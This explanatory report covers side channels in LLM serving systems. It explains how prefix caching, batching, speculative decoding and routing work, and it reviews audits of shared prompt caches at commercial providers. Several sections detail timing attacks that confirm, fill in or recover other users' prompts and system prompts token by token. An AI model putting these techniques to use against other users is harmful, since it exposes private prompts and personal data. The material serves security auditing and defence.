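# Security and monitoring risks of LLM serving optimizations

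## How do LLM servers share work between users?

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer LLMs over the internet run them on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), which many customers use at once. The serving stack is the software and hardware that takes a request, runs the model and returns the answer. A tenant is a customer or user who shares that stack with others and should not see their data.

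Running LLMs is expensive. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023) cites an estimate that one LLM request can cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Engineers have responded by reusing computation from earlier requests, processing many users' requests together, guessing tokens ahead of time, and choosing which machine or model should answer. These serving optimizations have made LLM services much cheaper and faster, but they also make an answer's speed, its route through the system and sometimes its wording depend on the text being processed or on what other users are doing. Most of the leaks and monitoring gaps that researchers have found in serving systems arise from this dependence.

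### The path of one request

A request first reaches the entry gateway, which identifies the tenant and admits the request. The router behind the gateway then decides which model or machine will handle it. Red Hat (2026) traces a request through a cluster that runs llm-d, an open-source system for spreading model traffic over many machines. The request passes through the cloud provider's load balancer to a gateway proxy, which pauses it, queries a separate routing process for a destination, and forwards it there. According to llm-d's *Architecture*, the routing layer also handles admission control, queues with several priorities, and protection against overload.

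The chosen machine runs a serving engine, such as the widely used, open-source vLLM. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes how vLLM handles a request. The engine converts the prompt into tokens, gives the request an identifier, records its arrival time and puts it in a waiting queue. In each step, a scheduler selects a group of requests, and the engine runs the model once over all of them and adds the resulting tokens to each request's answer. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) examines the code and documentation of the mainstream engines and finds that all of them work this way, with a cap on the number of tokens per step. In vLLM, the default cap is between 2,048 and 16,384, depending on the GPU's memory.

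The model answers in two stages. Prefill processes the whole prompt, over several steps if the prompt is long, and ends with the first output token. Decode then produces the rest of the answer, normally one token per pass through the model. All the prompt's tokens are known at the start, so the GPU can process them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed usually limits prefill. In decode, the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory again for every new token, so memory bandwidth is the limit. Some operators therefore run prefill and decode on separate servers and transfer the intermediate results between them. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov of the network and cloud company Cloudflare, reports that the 90th-percentile time per output token fell from about 100 milliseconds (ms) to between 20 and 30 ms after this change.

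Most chat services stream their answers, sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. The time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output token. It includes network delay, time in the queue and the prefill. Any user of a streaming service can measure it.

### Why two prompts can share the same computation

For every token, in every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. It uses the keys and values of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, which is how it takes context into account. The engine keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache, because recomputing them for each new output token would waste a lot of work.

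The formula for attention, the operation that combines tokens, shows why one user's KV cache can serve another user. Let $x_i$ be the input to a layer at position $i$. The layer multiplies $x_i$ by three fixed matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Its output at position $i$ is a weighted average of values:

$$o_i = w_{i1}v_1+\dots+w_{ii}v_i, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}}+\dots+e^{s_{ii}}}, \qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

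Here $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the resulting weight, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Both sums stop at $i$, so later tokens do not affect the result. Kwon and colleagues point out that every other operation in the model acts on each position separately. In the first layer, therefore, the key and value at position $i$ depend only on token $i$, while the output depends on tokens 1 to $i$. That output is the input to the second layer, so the second layer's keys and values at position $i$ depend only on tokens 1 to $i$. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

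Two prompts with the same beginning therefore have the same keys and values for that beginning, whatever comes after it and whoever sent it. *I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, gives some simple examples. In "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging", the tokens "I" and "enjoy" produce identical keys and values under the same model. In "How do you do?", the two "do" tokens produce different keys and values because different text precedes them. A prompt that begins "Help me translate this sentence" shares no keys or values with one that begins "Translate this sentence", however similar the requests are, because the first tokens differ.

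The KV cache is also large, which gives operators a second reason to share it. Kwon and colleagues calculate that OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, needs 800 kilobytes per token, because it stores two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number. A single request of 2,048 tokens can take up 1.6 gigabytes. When requests begin with the same text, storing the cache for that text only once leaves room for more users on the same GPU.

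### Prefix caching

Prefix caching, which many providers call prompt caching, reuses the KV cache of an earlier request when a new prompt begins with the same tokens. A request is a cache hit if the engine finds reusable stored computation and a miss otherwise.

vLLM's documentation, *Automatic Prefix Caching*, explains how the engine matches prompts. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. Two blocks therefore match only if all the text before them matches too. When a new prompt arrives, the scheduler looks up its blocks in order and stops at the first one that is missing. One example in the documentation uses blocks of four tokens and a prompt whose first ten tokens repeat an earlier request. The engine takes eight tokens from the cache and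 recomputes the other two because they do not fill a block. Another serving engine, SGLang, keeps a tree of token sequences, according to *SGLang* (2023), the paper that introduced it. The tree holds the model's answers as well as the users' prompts, so the next turn of a conversation can reuse both.

A cache hit removes the prefill work for the matching tokens but doesn't reduce the decode work. The benefit is greatest for long conversations and for agents (programs that call a model many times during a task), because each call resends the instructions, tool descriptions and history. *Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, explains that consecutive requests from an agent usually differ by only a few new lines. It also reports that the share of input tokens served from the cache rose from 60% to 80% at peak times when Cloudflare's heaviest internal users began marking their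 requests so that each session returned to where its cache was stored. vLLM enables prefix caching by default.

The drawback is that a request's speed now depends on who else has recently sent the same text. Providers choose how widely to share a cache. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, distinguish caches that serve a single user, one organization or every customer. Sun and Xiao report that commercial providers now generally limit sharing to an organization, workspace or account, though Gu and colleagues detected global sharing at several providers in 2024. An engine discards the least recently used cache blocks when it needs the memory, and providers describe retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours.

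### How large the difference is

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured how a cached prefix affects time to first token (TTFT), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, in vLLM on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The requests shared a prefix of 2,119 tokens, roughly the length of a detailed set of instructions. Reusing a cached copy of the prefix cut TTFT by 78%, from 149.6 ms to 32.8 ms.

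Such measurements can go wrong if some of the supposedly uncached requests hit the cache unnoticed. Addagada checked the server's own counters, which showed a hit rate of 0.7% among the uncached requests. Each condition had 50 requests, in two blocks that agreed to within 1.14%. A shorter prefix of 1,447 tokens gave a smaller gap, 104.1 ms uncached against 38.7 ms cached, as expected if the saving comes from skipped prefill. The effect is evidently not specific to vLLM, since a repeat using the llama.cpp engine and a smaller model on an Apple M4 chip gave 1,861 ms uncached against 173 ms cached for a prefix of 781 tokens.

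All of the A100 times were measured inside the server, so they exclude network delay. Customers connecting over the internet see noisier times, but a constant network delay affects hits and misses equally and doesn't change the gap between them. Only variation between requests can obscure the gap, and that variation would have to be around 100 ms to hide a gap of this size in a single reading. Queues on a busy server also add noise, which may hide the gap when prefixes are short. Even when individual readings overlap, repeated readings can distinguish hits from misses. Gu and colleagues did this on commercial services, using response times measured on the client's side.

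A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or packet size, that reveals something about hidden data. The problem is much older than LLMs. The Flush+Reload attack of 2014 read activity through a processor's shared cache, and the Meltdown and Spectre attacks also relied on cache timing. Web pages have used loading times to infer what a visitor's browser had already stored. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an optimization improves the average case but introduces variation that an attacker can exploit.

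### Continuous batching

Engines run many requests through the model together because loading its weights from memory takes the same time for one request as for fifty. Requests arrive at different times and have answers of different lengths, so in a fixed batch, early requests would wait for late ones to arrive, and requests with short answers would wait for those with long ones to finish. Continuous batching avoids this by removing finished requests and adding new ones after every step. If there is room, a new request waits for one step instead of a whole batch.

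Users of the same machine then affect each other's speed. Gordic notes that a larger batch raises the total number of tokens per second but lengthens the gap between consecutive tokens for each user. A cache hit also affects other users' requests. It shortens one request's prefill, and because the scheduler does not idle while work is waiting, everything queued behind that request moves forward. On an otherwise idle L40S GPU, Sun and Xiao found that a hit of 1,024 tokens let all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier.

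The order in which a server handles requests can also depend on other users. *SGLang* proposes serving first the requests that share the longest prefix with the cache, which avoids discarding entries just before they are needed. Under that policy, a request may be served before an earlier one because another user recently sent text that begins the same way. Sun and Xiao report that mainstream engines now admit requests in order of arrival by default, so this effect depends on how the operator configures the engine.

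Batching can change the words of an answer, even with the same model weights and prompt, because the output can depend on how many other users' requests are in the batch. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPU programs often split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies this effect of batch size as the largest source of variation when a user sends the same prompt repeatedly.

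Gordic explains that vLLM joins all the sequences in a batch into one long sequence. Position numbers and masks then restrict each request to its own tokens. Separation between users at this level depends on correct indexing, so an indexing error could break it.

### Speculative decoding

Since decode spends most of its time loading weights, the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity, which speculative decoding uses. A method that needs little compute, often a much smaller model, drafts several tokens. The main model checks them all in a single pass and accepts or rejects them from left to right, using a rule that leaves the output distribution unchanged. If it accepts the drafts, the user gets several tokens from one pass of the main model. *DiFR* (2025) puts the typical speedup at two to three times.

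With speculative decoding, speed depends on how predictable the text is. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several variants on vLLM and found that the number of accepted tokens varied markedly between datasets, between requests and between positions within one answer. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage for agents, whose calls to software tools follow a rigid format that a small model can guess easily. It is also a security concern, because the timing of a streamed answer carries some information about its content.

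Other users also affect the speedup from speculative decoding, though less directly. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) models how the speedup changes with the number of incoming requests. It explains that the speedup often shrinks as the server gets busier because full batches leave less spare capacity for checking drafts.

### Routing

A large service runs many copies of a model, and a cached prefix is of little use if the next request goes to a machine without it. Routers therefore weigh each machine's queue length against its cache contents. Red Hat describes a router with one component that scores queues, another that scores matching prefixes, and a third that selects the machine with the highest score. Good routing saves prefill work and avoids overloading some machines while others are idle.

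The choice of machine depends on the tenant's own text, the text that earlier users left in the caches, and the current load. Some designs need this routing less than others. Cloudflare shares one cache across all the machines in a cluster, and Chen and colleagues say this removes the need to send a session back to the same machine within the cluster.

Some routers also choose between models, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Routing services, companies that forward their customers' requests to several model providers, add a choice of provider and another business that handles the prompt. In both cases, the answer may come from a model the user did not expect.

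### Who can observe what, and what can go wrong

Three observers matter, and they have different views of the system.

Another tenant can send requests and study the timing and content of the replies, as well as the usage figures on the bill. If the cache is shared, the tenant may learn from a cache hit that someone recently sent a given text, but not who sent it.

Someone on the network, such as an internet provider or the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot, can see the victim's traffic. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. This observer often knows whose connection it is, whereas another tenant usually does not.

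Someone who can read the logs may not need to infer anything. Chen and colleagues write that Cloudflare reports the number of cached tokens to customers as a usage metric, and the router in Red Hat's example logs an identifier for each request. If a log also contains prompts or answers, everyone with access to it can read them.

A side channel can leak a secret even when every component works as designed. The cache returns the right data to the right request, but someone can infer the secret from how quickly it does so.

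Direct delivery means that one user's data arrives in another user's answer. This normally requires a fault. For example, according to vLLM's documentation, if an operator chooses a fast but weak hash function, two different blocks could in theory receive the same fingerprint, which could leak private information between tenants. vLLM has used a cryptographic hash by default since version 0.11. A semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns them when a new question is similar enough to an old one, carries a related risk even without a software error. If tenants share the cache, one tenant can receive an answer that the model wrote for another.

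The remaining failure is a safety check or log that misses something, which can happen without any secret leaking. One setting in Red Hat's configuration makes the gateway fall back to ordinary load balancing if the routing process is unreachable. Customers still get their answers, but if an operator has put a content check or an audit record in that process, requests served during the outage will skip it. The alternative setting drops those requests, which prevents them from skipping the check but makes the service less available.

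## Have commercial providers shared cached prompts between customers?

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested 17 companies that sell access to language models. They detected prompt caching at eight and found that seven of those shared a cache among all customers. Anyone with an account at one of those seven could, in principle, find out whether another customer had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. Several of the companies have since changed their systems. The large providers now say they share caches much more narrowly, though outsiders have checked only some of those claims.

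### Three levels of sharing

With per-user caching, a request can hit only entries that the same user created, so other users learn nothing about that user's text from the cache.

With per-organization caching, a request can hit cache entries created by anyone in the same organization, which is a group of users who share a billing account, such as a company or a research lab. Members can therefore learn about each other's prompts. Gu and colleagues consider this risk slight because the organization's owner decides who joins, but they give the example of a chief executive whose prompts contain business data that other staff should not see.

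With global caching, a request can hit a cache entry created by any customer of the service, so every customer is exposed to every other, including competitors.

Even with global caching, a cache hit only confirms an attacker's guess about a prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts but could not do so in practice.

### How the audit worked

The researchers used pairs of accounts, one as the victim and the other as the attacker. To test for global sharing, for example, they used two accounts from different organizations.

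They then collected two sets of response times. For the first, the victim account sent a prompt of random letters, and the attacker account then sent a prompt with the same beginning, which would be a cache hit if the provider shared cached prompts between the two accounts. For the second, the attacker account sent fresh random text, which was almost certain to miss the cache because nobody would have sent it before.

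If the provider does not share a cache between the accounts, both procedures produce only misses, so the two sets of times should follow the same distribution. A clear difference between them is therefore evidence of a shared cache. This approach works without knowledge of the provider's software or assumptions about how fast a hit should be.

Gu and colleagues compared the sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

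$$D=\max_t\,\bigl[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\bigr]$$

Here $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ is the share of requests in the first set that finished within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ is the same share for the second set. The test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap of at least $D$ if the distributions were identical. The audit used 5,000-token prompts and 250 readings per set. With that many readings, the p-value is roughly $e^{-250D^2}$.

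The researchers reported caching only if the p-value was below $10^{-8}$, with a stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service. This requires a $D$ of at least about 0.27, which means that at some point in time the share of finished requests was at least about 27 percentage points higher in the first set. A false alarm at that threshold is extremely unlikely, even across dozens of tests.

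A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because it may mean either that the provider has no shared cache or that the time saved was too small to detect. The audit also covered only one or two models per provider, usually small and cheap ones.

### What the audit found in 2024

The seven providers with global sharing were Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache served text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers that software can use for search. At the other five, it served a small Llama chat model.

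OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches within an organization, but the audit found no sign of sharing between organizations. Both companies' documentation described this boundary, so Gu and colleagues did not count it as a vulnerability. The match between the documentation and the audit's results also suggests that the audit's method works.

The researchers calculated average precision to measure how well an attacker could classify a single response, because a statistically significant difference does not guarantee correct classification. Precision is the share of responses labelled as hits that came from the hit procedure, averaged here over every possible trade-off between catching more hits and raising fewer false alarms. With two sets of equal size, guessing would score about 0.5. Most services scored near 0.8, with a range from about 0.7 at Lepton to 1.0 at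 Replicate. Replicate's p-value of $8.6\times10^{-150}$ is the smallest possible with 250 readings per set, and occurs only if every reading in the hit set is faster than every reading in the miss set.

At several services, precision was close to perfect for the fastest responses, so an unusually fast reply was strong evidence of a cache hit. A reply at ordinary speed was only weak evidence that the prompt had not been cached, because the request might have reached a server that did not hold the entry. The researchers could time four models both from their own computers and from figures that the server returned. Internet delays had little effect for three of them, where the two methods gave average precisions within 0.02 of each other. For the fourth, GPT-4o mini, average precision was 0.79 with client timing and 0.86 with server timing.

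Exposure was limited because detection depended on long prompts. In follow-up tests at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, average precision was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as prompts became very short. A typical one-line question would have been hard to detect, unlike a long document or an application's standard instructions.

Detection also depended on how many times the victim account had sent the prompt. For five of the nine models with detectable caching, one earlier request was enough. Deep Infra and Lepton needed five in the test of global sharing, and the OpenAI and Azure embedding models needed 25, perhaps because those services spread requests at random over servers with separate caches. A prompt that a customer sent only once was probably harder to detect on those services.

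### What the cache revealed about an OpenAI model

The audit also produced evidence that text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only model, a detail OpenAI had not published. Prefix caching is possible in decoder-only models because later tokens do not affect earlier ones. In embedding models that are encoders, changing the end of a prompt would also change the keys and values at the beginning, so prefix caching would not work.

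Gu and colleagues got cache hits from the OpenAI model on prompts with the same beginning and different endings. The embedding changed with the ending, so OpenAI was not just returning a stored embedding. Assuming the model is a Transformer, as nearly all current language models are, they concluded that it is decoder-only. Limiting each cache to one user would not hide the architecture, because anyone can run the same comparison on their own prompts.

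The embeddings also differed slightly between cache hits and misses. When the researchers sent the same prompt repeatedly, some replies took about 35 ms instead of the usual 90 ms. Most of these fast replies contained numbers that differed from the normal ones by $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$. The researchers suspect that OpenAI stored the cached keys and values with fewer digits.

### Token counts as a second signal

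DeepSeek had announced a prompt cache before the audit, but the timing test did not detect it (p = 0.75), even though the researchers had produced cache hits. They knew this because DeepSeek's replies included the number of input tokens that came from the cache. They used the same counts to confirm DeepSeek's statement that it kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues do not explain why the timing test failed. The time saved may have been too small to detect at the prompt length they tested. When DeepSeek launched its on-disk cache, it advertised a drop in time to first token from 13 seconds to 500 ms, but that was for a 128,000-token prompt, about 25 times as long as those in the audit.

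A count of cached tokens is a better signal of a cache hit than response time. It has no noise, so one reply is enough to detect a hit, and it also gives the length of the match. A provider could delay hits so that they look like misses, but a customer who can read the count would still detect them. Removing the count would not hide hits either if the bill still showed the discount for cached tokens, which OpenAI puts at up to 95%.

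OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek all now return these counts, which customers need to check their bills and see whether caching is working. The counts reveal something about other people only when those people share the cache, so who shares the cache matters more than the timing.

Some providers also report less detailed counts than others. Microsoft requires a match of at least 1,024 tokens and then counts further matches in steps of 128. On OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onward, a match can end only at certain points, by default the ends of messages, so someone who guesses half of a long message correctly learns nothing from that half.

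### Disclosure and fixes

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their results to every provider where they had detected caching. They gave the companies 60 days to respond before publication and waited longer than that. At least five made changes, including turning off sharing between organizations and updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the global sharing in its embedding service before the paper came out. The researchers do not name the other companies that made changes, so it is unclear from the paper whether all seven ended global sharing.

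### What the large providers say in 2026

OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft now state in their documentation that they limit each cache to a customer's account or part of it. Anthropic states the same in *Prompt caching*, as does AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on its product page. DeepSeek made a similar promise at its 2024 launch, but its current guide, *Context Caching*, covers storage times without giving a sharing boundary. The companies define the boundary differently and keep entries for very different lengths of time.

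| Provider | Who can share a cache | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours on recent models, and at most 24 hours |
| Anthropic | One workspace on its own service | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by use |
| Google Cloud | One project | At most 24 hours for automatic caching |
| Microsoft Azure | One subscription | At most 1 hour after last use, or at most 24 hours with extended retention |
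| Amazon Bedrock | One account | 5 minutes, or 1 hour for some models |
| DeepSeek | One user, according to the 2024 announcement | Usually a few hours to a few days after last use |

Cache isolation can depend on where a customer buys the model. Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organization, on its own service and on Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, it describes separation by organization only. A company that uses workspaces to keep two teams' caches apart could lose that separation by moving to Bedrock.

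Entries also last longer than they used to. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, it always removed entries within an hour of their last use, but the limit is now 24 hours. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports 1-hour duration for prompt caching* (2026) announced in January that entries for some Claude models could last an hour, up from five minutes.

In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* described a cache that existed only in memory. For some newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Google now moves cache entries to durable storage by default when memory runs short. Anthropic still keeps cached keys and values only in memory.

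Longer storage gives anyone who shares the cache more time to find an entry. It also makes it harder to tell from a cache hit when the earlier request was made, which may matter if an attacker wants to link a prompt to a particular person.

Customers' control over caching varies by provider. Google lets them turn off all automatic caching or only the durable part. Anthropic caches only when a request enables it. Microsoft offers no way to opt out, and for models newer than GPT-5.4 it supports only the 24-hour policy. With OpenAI's recent models, customers can send a request without caching it, but no OpenAI customer can delete a cached entry manually, so someone who caches sensitive text by mistake has to wait for it to expire.

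### Users of the same application

A provider's customer is often a company with users of its own. If a legal advice app sends everyone's questions through one account, an organization-wide cache can cover all of the app's users, who may be strangers to each other. Gu and colleagues call the risk slight because an owner controls who joins the organization, but that reason does not apply to an app that anyone can sign up for.

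Whether one user can learn about another then depends on how the developer built the app. Many apps put the same instructions at the start of every prompt, so two users who paste in the same document produce the same prefix. A user may detect a cache hit from the response time if the app streams its answers, or from the token count if the app passes it on.

OpenAI now documents this risk as "cache-hit probing" and suggests that developers give each customer or user a separate cache key. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* describes a similar option, in which a business attaches an identifier for each of its users and DeepSeek separates their caches. Google advises developers of agents to limit cached prompts and outputs to each user's session. All three measures depend on the developer, and an app that sends all its traffic through one account without them may let its users share cache entries.

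Some apps unintentionally prevent their users from sharing cached prompts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, includes the working directory and details of the user's computer in each conversation. Sessions in different directories therefore have different prefixes and can't reuse each other's cache entries. Anthropic also tells developers who run many automated processes how to leave out the machine-specific parts of the instructions so that more machines can share a cache.

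### Which policies outsiders have tested

Gu and colleagues' tests support the cache-sharing boundaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek described for their chat models in 2024. The tests detected no caching in Azure's chat model or in the Google and Amazon models tested, so they provide no evidence about the boundaries those companies describe today. All of the tests predate the longer cache lifetimes and Google's durable storage.

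A separate audit examined OpenRouter, a routing service. The available evidence on Anthropic's separation of workspaces, OpenAI's cache keys and DeepSeek's user identifiers comes from the companies' own documentation.

Checking these boundaries can be inexpensive. In 2024, the largest tests of chat models cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each. Token counts could simplify these checks, as they did with DeepSeek, but an auditor who relies on them must trust the provider to report every cache hit. Response times are noisier, but they can reveal a shared cache that the provider has not disclosed.

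## How much of another user's prompt can cache timing reveal?

A cache hit shows only that a guess matches the beginning of a stored prompt. How much an attacker can learn from a series of guesses depends mostly on what they already know. In published tests, researchers have detected known documents through a commercial service, filled in parts of a medical form on their own server, and reconstructed whole prompts on laboratory servers that let them check one token at a time. The researchers controlled the victims in all of these tests, so none of the results comes from a stranger's prompt.

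### Four goals, from easy to hard

The easiest goal is to confirm one guess. An attacker who already has a document, or a value such as an account number, may only want to know whether someone else has sent it, and Addagada points out that finding out can take a single request. The answer can be useful even if the document isn't secret. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a law firm that processes files with an LLM and so reveals its part in a merger before the deal is public.

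An attacker with a list of candidate texts needs at most one request per candidate to find which one is in another user's prompt. For example, an attacker with 200 company reports could check which of them a rival investor is analysing.

Filling a gap in a known template is harder. Many apps insert the user's input into fixed wording that an attacker may know. The number of guesses needed then depends on how many values the gap can take. An age field has about a hundred possible values, while a description of symptoms can take almost any form. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacked a medical template with both kinds of field.

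Recovering free text is the hardest goal, and the number of guesses it takes depends on how small a match the attacker can detect. An attacker who can detect only a match of the whole prompt might have to try $V^L$ sequences, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and $L$ is the number in the prompt. For a vocabulary of 152,000 and a prompt of ten tokens, that is about $10^{52}$. An attacker who can detect each additional matching token can find the tokens one at a time, with at most $V\times L$ guesses, or about 1.5 million in the same example. Attackers need far fewer guesses if a language model suggests likely tokens first. Wu and colleagues did this in an attack called PROMPTPEEK, and *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later reduced the number of guesses further.

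### Why the success rates are not comparable

These papers report similar-looking percentages for very different achievements.

| Test | What the attacker had | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, documents | The full text of each document | Telling whether the victim had uploaded it | 89% |
| Song and colleagues, system prompts | A large collection of similar prompts | Recovering a token | 89% |
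| Zheng and colleagues, medical form | The template and similar patient records | Recovering the disease field exactly | 62% |
| Wu and colleagues, whole prompts | No knowledge of the prompt | Recovering all or part of the prompt | 95% |
| Wang and colleagues, financial questions | Similar questions | Recovering the prompt within 1,000 requests | 90% |

The two rates of 89% come from the same paper but measure success at very different tasks. In the document test, the attacker answered a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would be right half the time. In the system prompt test, the attacker had to find the right token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Addagada argues that rates from different papers are comparable only if the attackers had the same goal and the same prior knowledge.

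### Confirming documents and topics

Song and colleagues tested the easier goals on a commercial service. They built an app that summarized documents and sent all its users' files to DeepSeek through one account, so the users shared a cache. The attacker had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, and the victim uploaded half of them. The attacker identified the uploaded documents from the time to first token (TTFT) alone, with an average accuracy of 89% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

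Cached documents were easier to detect when they were long, because response time grew with length for uncached documents but stayed low for cached ones. This may explain why Gu and colleagues, who used shorter prompts, could not detect DeepSeek's cache from response times.

The test also included an unusually high share of uploaded documents. If an attacker checked 100 documents and the victim had uploaded only one of them, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about five false alarms, and the attacker would need further evidence to pick out the real match.

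Semantic caches are easier to search than prefix caches because a guess only has to resemble the victim's question. A hit also skips the model, so the answer arrives in milliseconds instead of seconds. Song and colleagues set up a local chatbot with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and tested whether an attacker could discover that someone had asked about a named person with a particular medical condition. The attack detected 407 of 500 such prompts (81.4%) with one request each and 477 (95.4%) with five.

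With five requests, the average false-positive rate was 5.6%. Half of the victim's other prompts were about unrelated subjects and almost never caused a false alarm, which lowered the average. When a prompt named the same person with a different condition, the rate was 15.2%. The attack was therefore better at detecting that someone had asked about a person's health than at identifying the condition.

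Zheng and colleagues also attacked GPTCache, using questions from 13 areas of law. Their success rate ranged from 43% for infringement to 100% for traffic accidents and two other areas, with about 30 test questions per area. The attacker succeeded by finding a question similar enough to the victim's to hit the cache, which revealed the gist of the victim's question but not its wording.

### Filling in a medical form

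For their attack on prefix caching, Zheng and colleagues imitated an online medical service. Its prompt had six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and main complaint. The attacker knew the template and had learned which conditions and symptoms tend to occur together from about 16,000 records drawn from real patient-doctor conversations. The researchers ran the service on their own GPUs, using vLLM with 16-token blocks and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

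Because a prefix cache matches text only from the start of the prompt, the attacker had to get each field right before trying the next. The attacker needed few guesses for age and gender. The fields for disease history and symptoms accepted any text, but the form padded them to a fixed length, which probably helped the attacker by keeping later fields in predictable places.

The researchers then added realistic limits: five minutes per attack, 5,000 requests per minute and a 250,000-token cache. They compared several ways of choosing guesses. The best recovery rates were 62% for the disease field (67.5% without the limits), 13.5% for symptoms (53.75% without) and 12.5% for all six fields together (49% without). The limits only slightly reduced recovery of the disease field, but they cut recovery of all six fields to about a quarter of the earlier rate.

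No method achieved all of the best results. The method that scored 62% on diseases recovered all six fields in only 9.5% of cases. A specially trained language model recovered 54% of disease fields without limits but none with them, because it needed too many guesses.

### Recovering prompts one token at a time

Wu and colleagues presented PROMPTPEEK, an attack that recovers another user's prompt token by token, at NDSS in 2025. It relies on the order in which the server handles requests rather than on the raw delay. The researchers used SGLang with its longest-prefix-first policy, which puts requests with the longest cached prefix first. The attacker uses their own language model to generate possible next tokens and sends requests that try them. If one of them matches the victim's prompt, the server handles that request before the other guesses. The attacker then adds the matching token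 to the recovered text and repeats the process.

Addagada instead describes PROMPTPEEK as comparing response times across a list of known prompts, which would be much easier because the attacker only has to choose among candidates. The distinction also affects who is exposed, because serving requests in order of arrival, now the default in mainstream engines, removes PROMPTPEEK's original signal, but attacks that measure delay remain possible.

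Wu and colleagues tested PROMPTPEEK against a server running Llama2-13B on one 80 GB A100 GPU. They tried three levels of prior knowledge and averaged the results over three collections of prompts.

| What the attacker knew | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The template, but not the user's input | 99% | 99% |
| The input and the answer, but not the template | 98% | 91% |
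| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 81% |

The 95% rate is lower when partial recoveries are excluded. With no prior knowledge, the attacker fully recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions and 120 of 153 prompts that gave the model a role to play, but only 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace. The marketplace prompts contained typos, emojis and irregular formatting, which made the next token hard to predict.

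Over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten attempts to guess, but a few took thousands. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 attempts without prior knowledge and 24 with it. If the attacker cannot guess a token, the attack ends and everything after that token stays hidden. With no prior knowledge, recovering a prompt took an average of 1,502 to 4,843 guesses, depending on the collection. These counts exclude the extra requests that the attacker sends to make the change in order visible.

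An attacker can recover short personal details with few requests. In one health template, 60 requests were enough to recover the user's gender, age, weight and height. Partial recovery can also do harm. In a longer budgeting template, the attacker recovered only the first part of the input, but that part contained the user's monthly income and regular expenses.

The success rates come from tests with only one user sending prompts. In a separate test with more simulated users, the average length of the recovered text held steady up to about 200 users and then fell sharply, because the additional requests filled the GPU's memory and pushed out the victim's cached prompt before the attacker could finish.

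Wu and colleagues identify three conditions that together make such an attack possible:

- The server keeps cached prompts for as long as it has memory, which gives the attacker time to guess.
- Users can observe whether their requests reused cached data.
- Users can send many requests and have extensive control over their settings.

Song and colleagues recovered text from TTFT itself, so their attack does not depend on the scheduling policy. Their target was a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before each user's message. They estimate that caching one more token shortens TTFT by only about 0.045 ms on a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.45 ms on one with 70 billion. Addagada's measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model imply a similar reduction of 0.055 ms per token.

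A single reading was too noisy to detect such a difference reliably, even on a local network with a 70-billion-parameter model. With one reading, the attacker correctly identified 88% of cache hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. Combining repeated readings improved these figures to 99% and 0.3%. The attacker could repeat readings by clearing the cache and then making the chatbot load its system prompt again.

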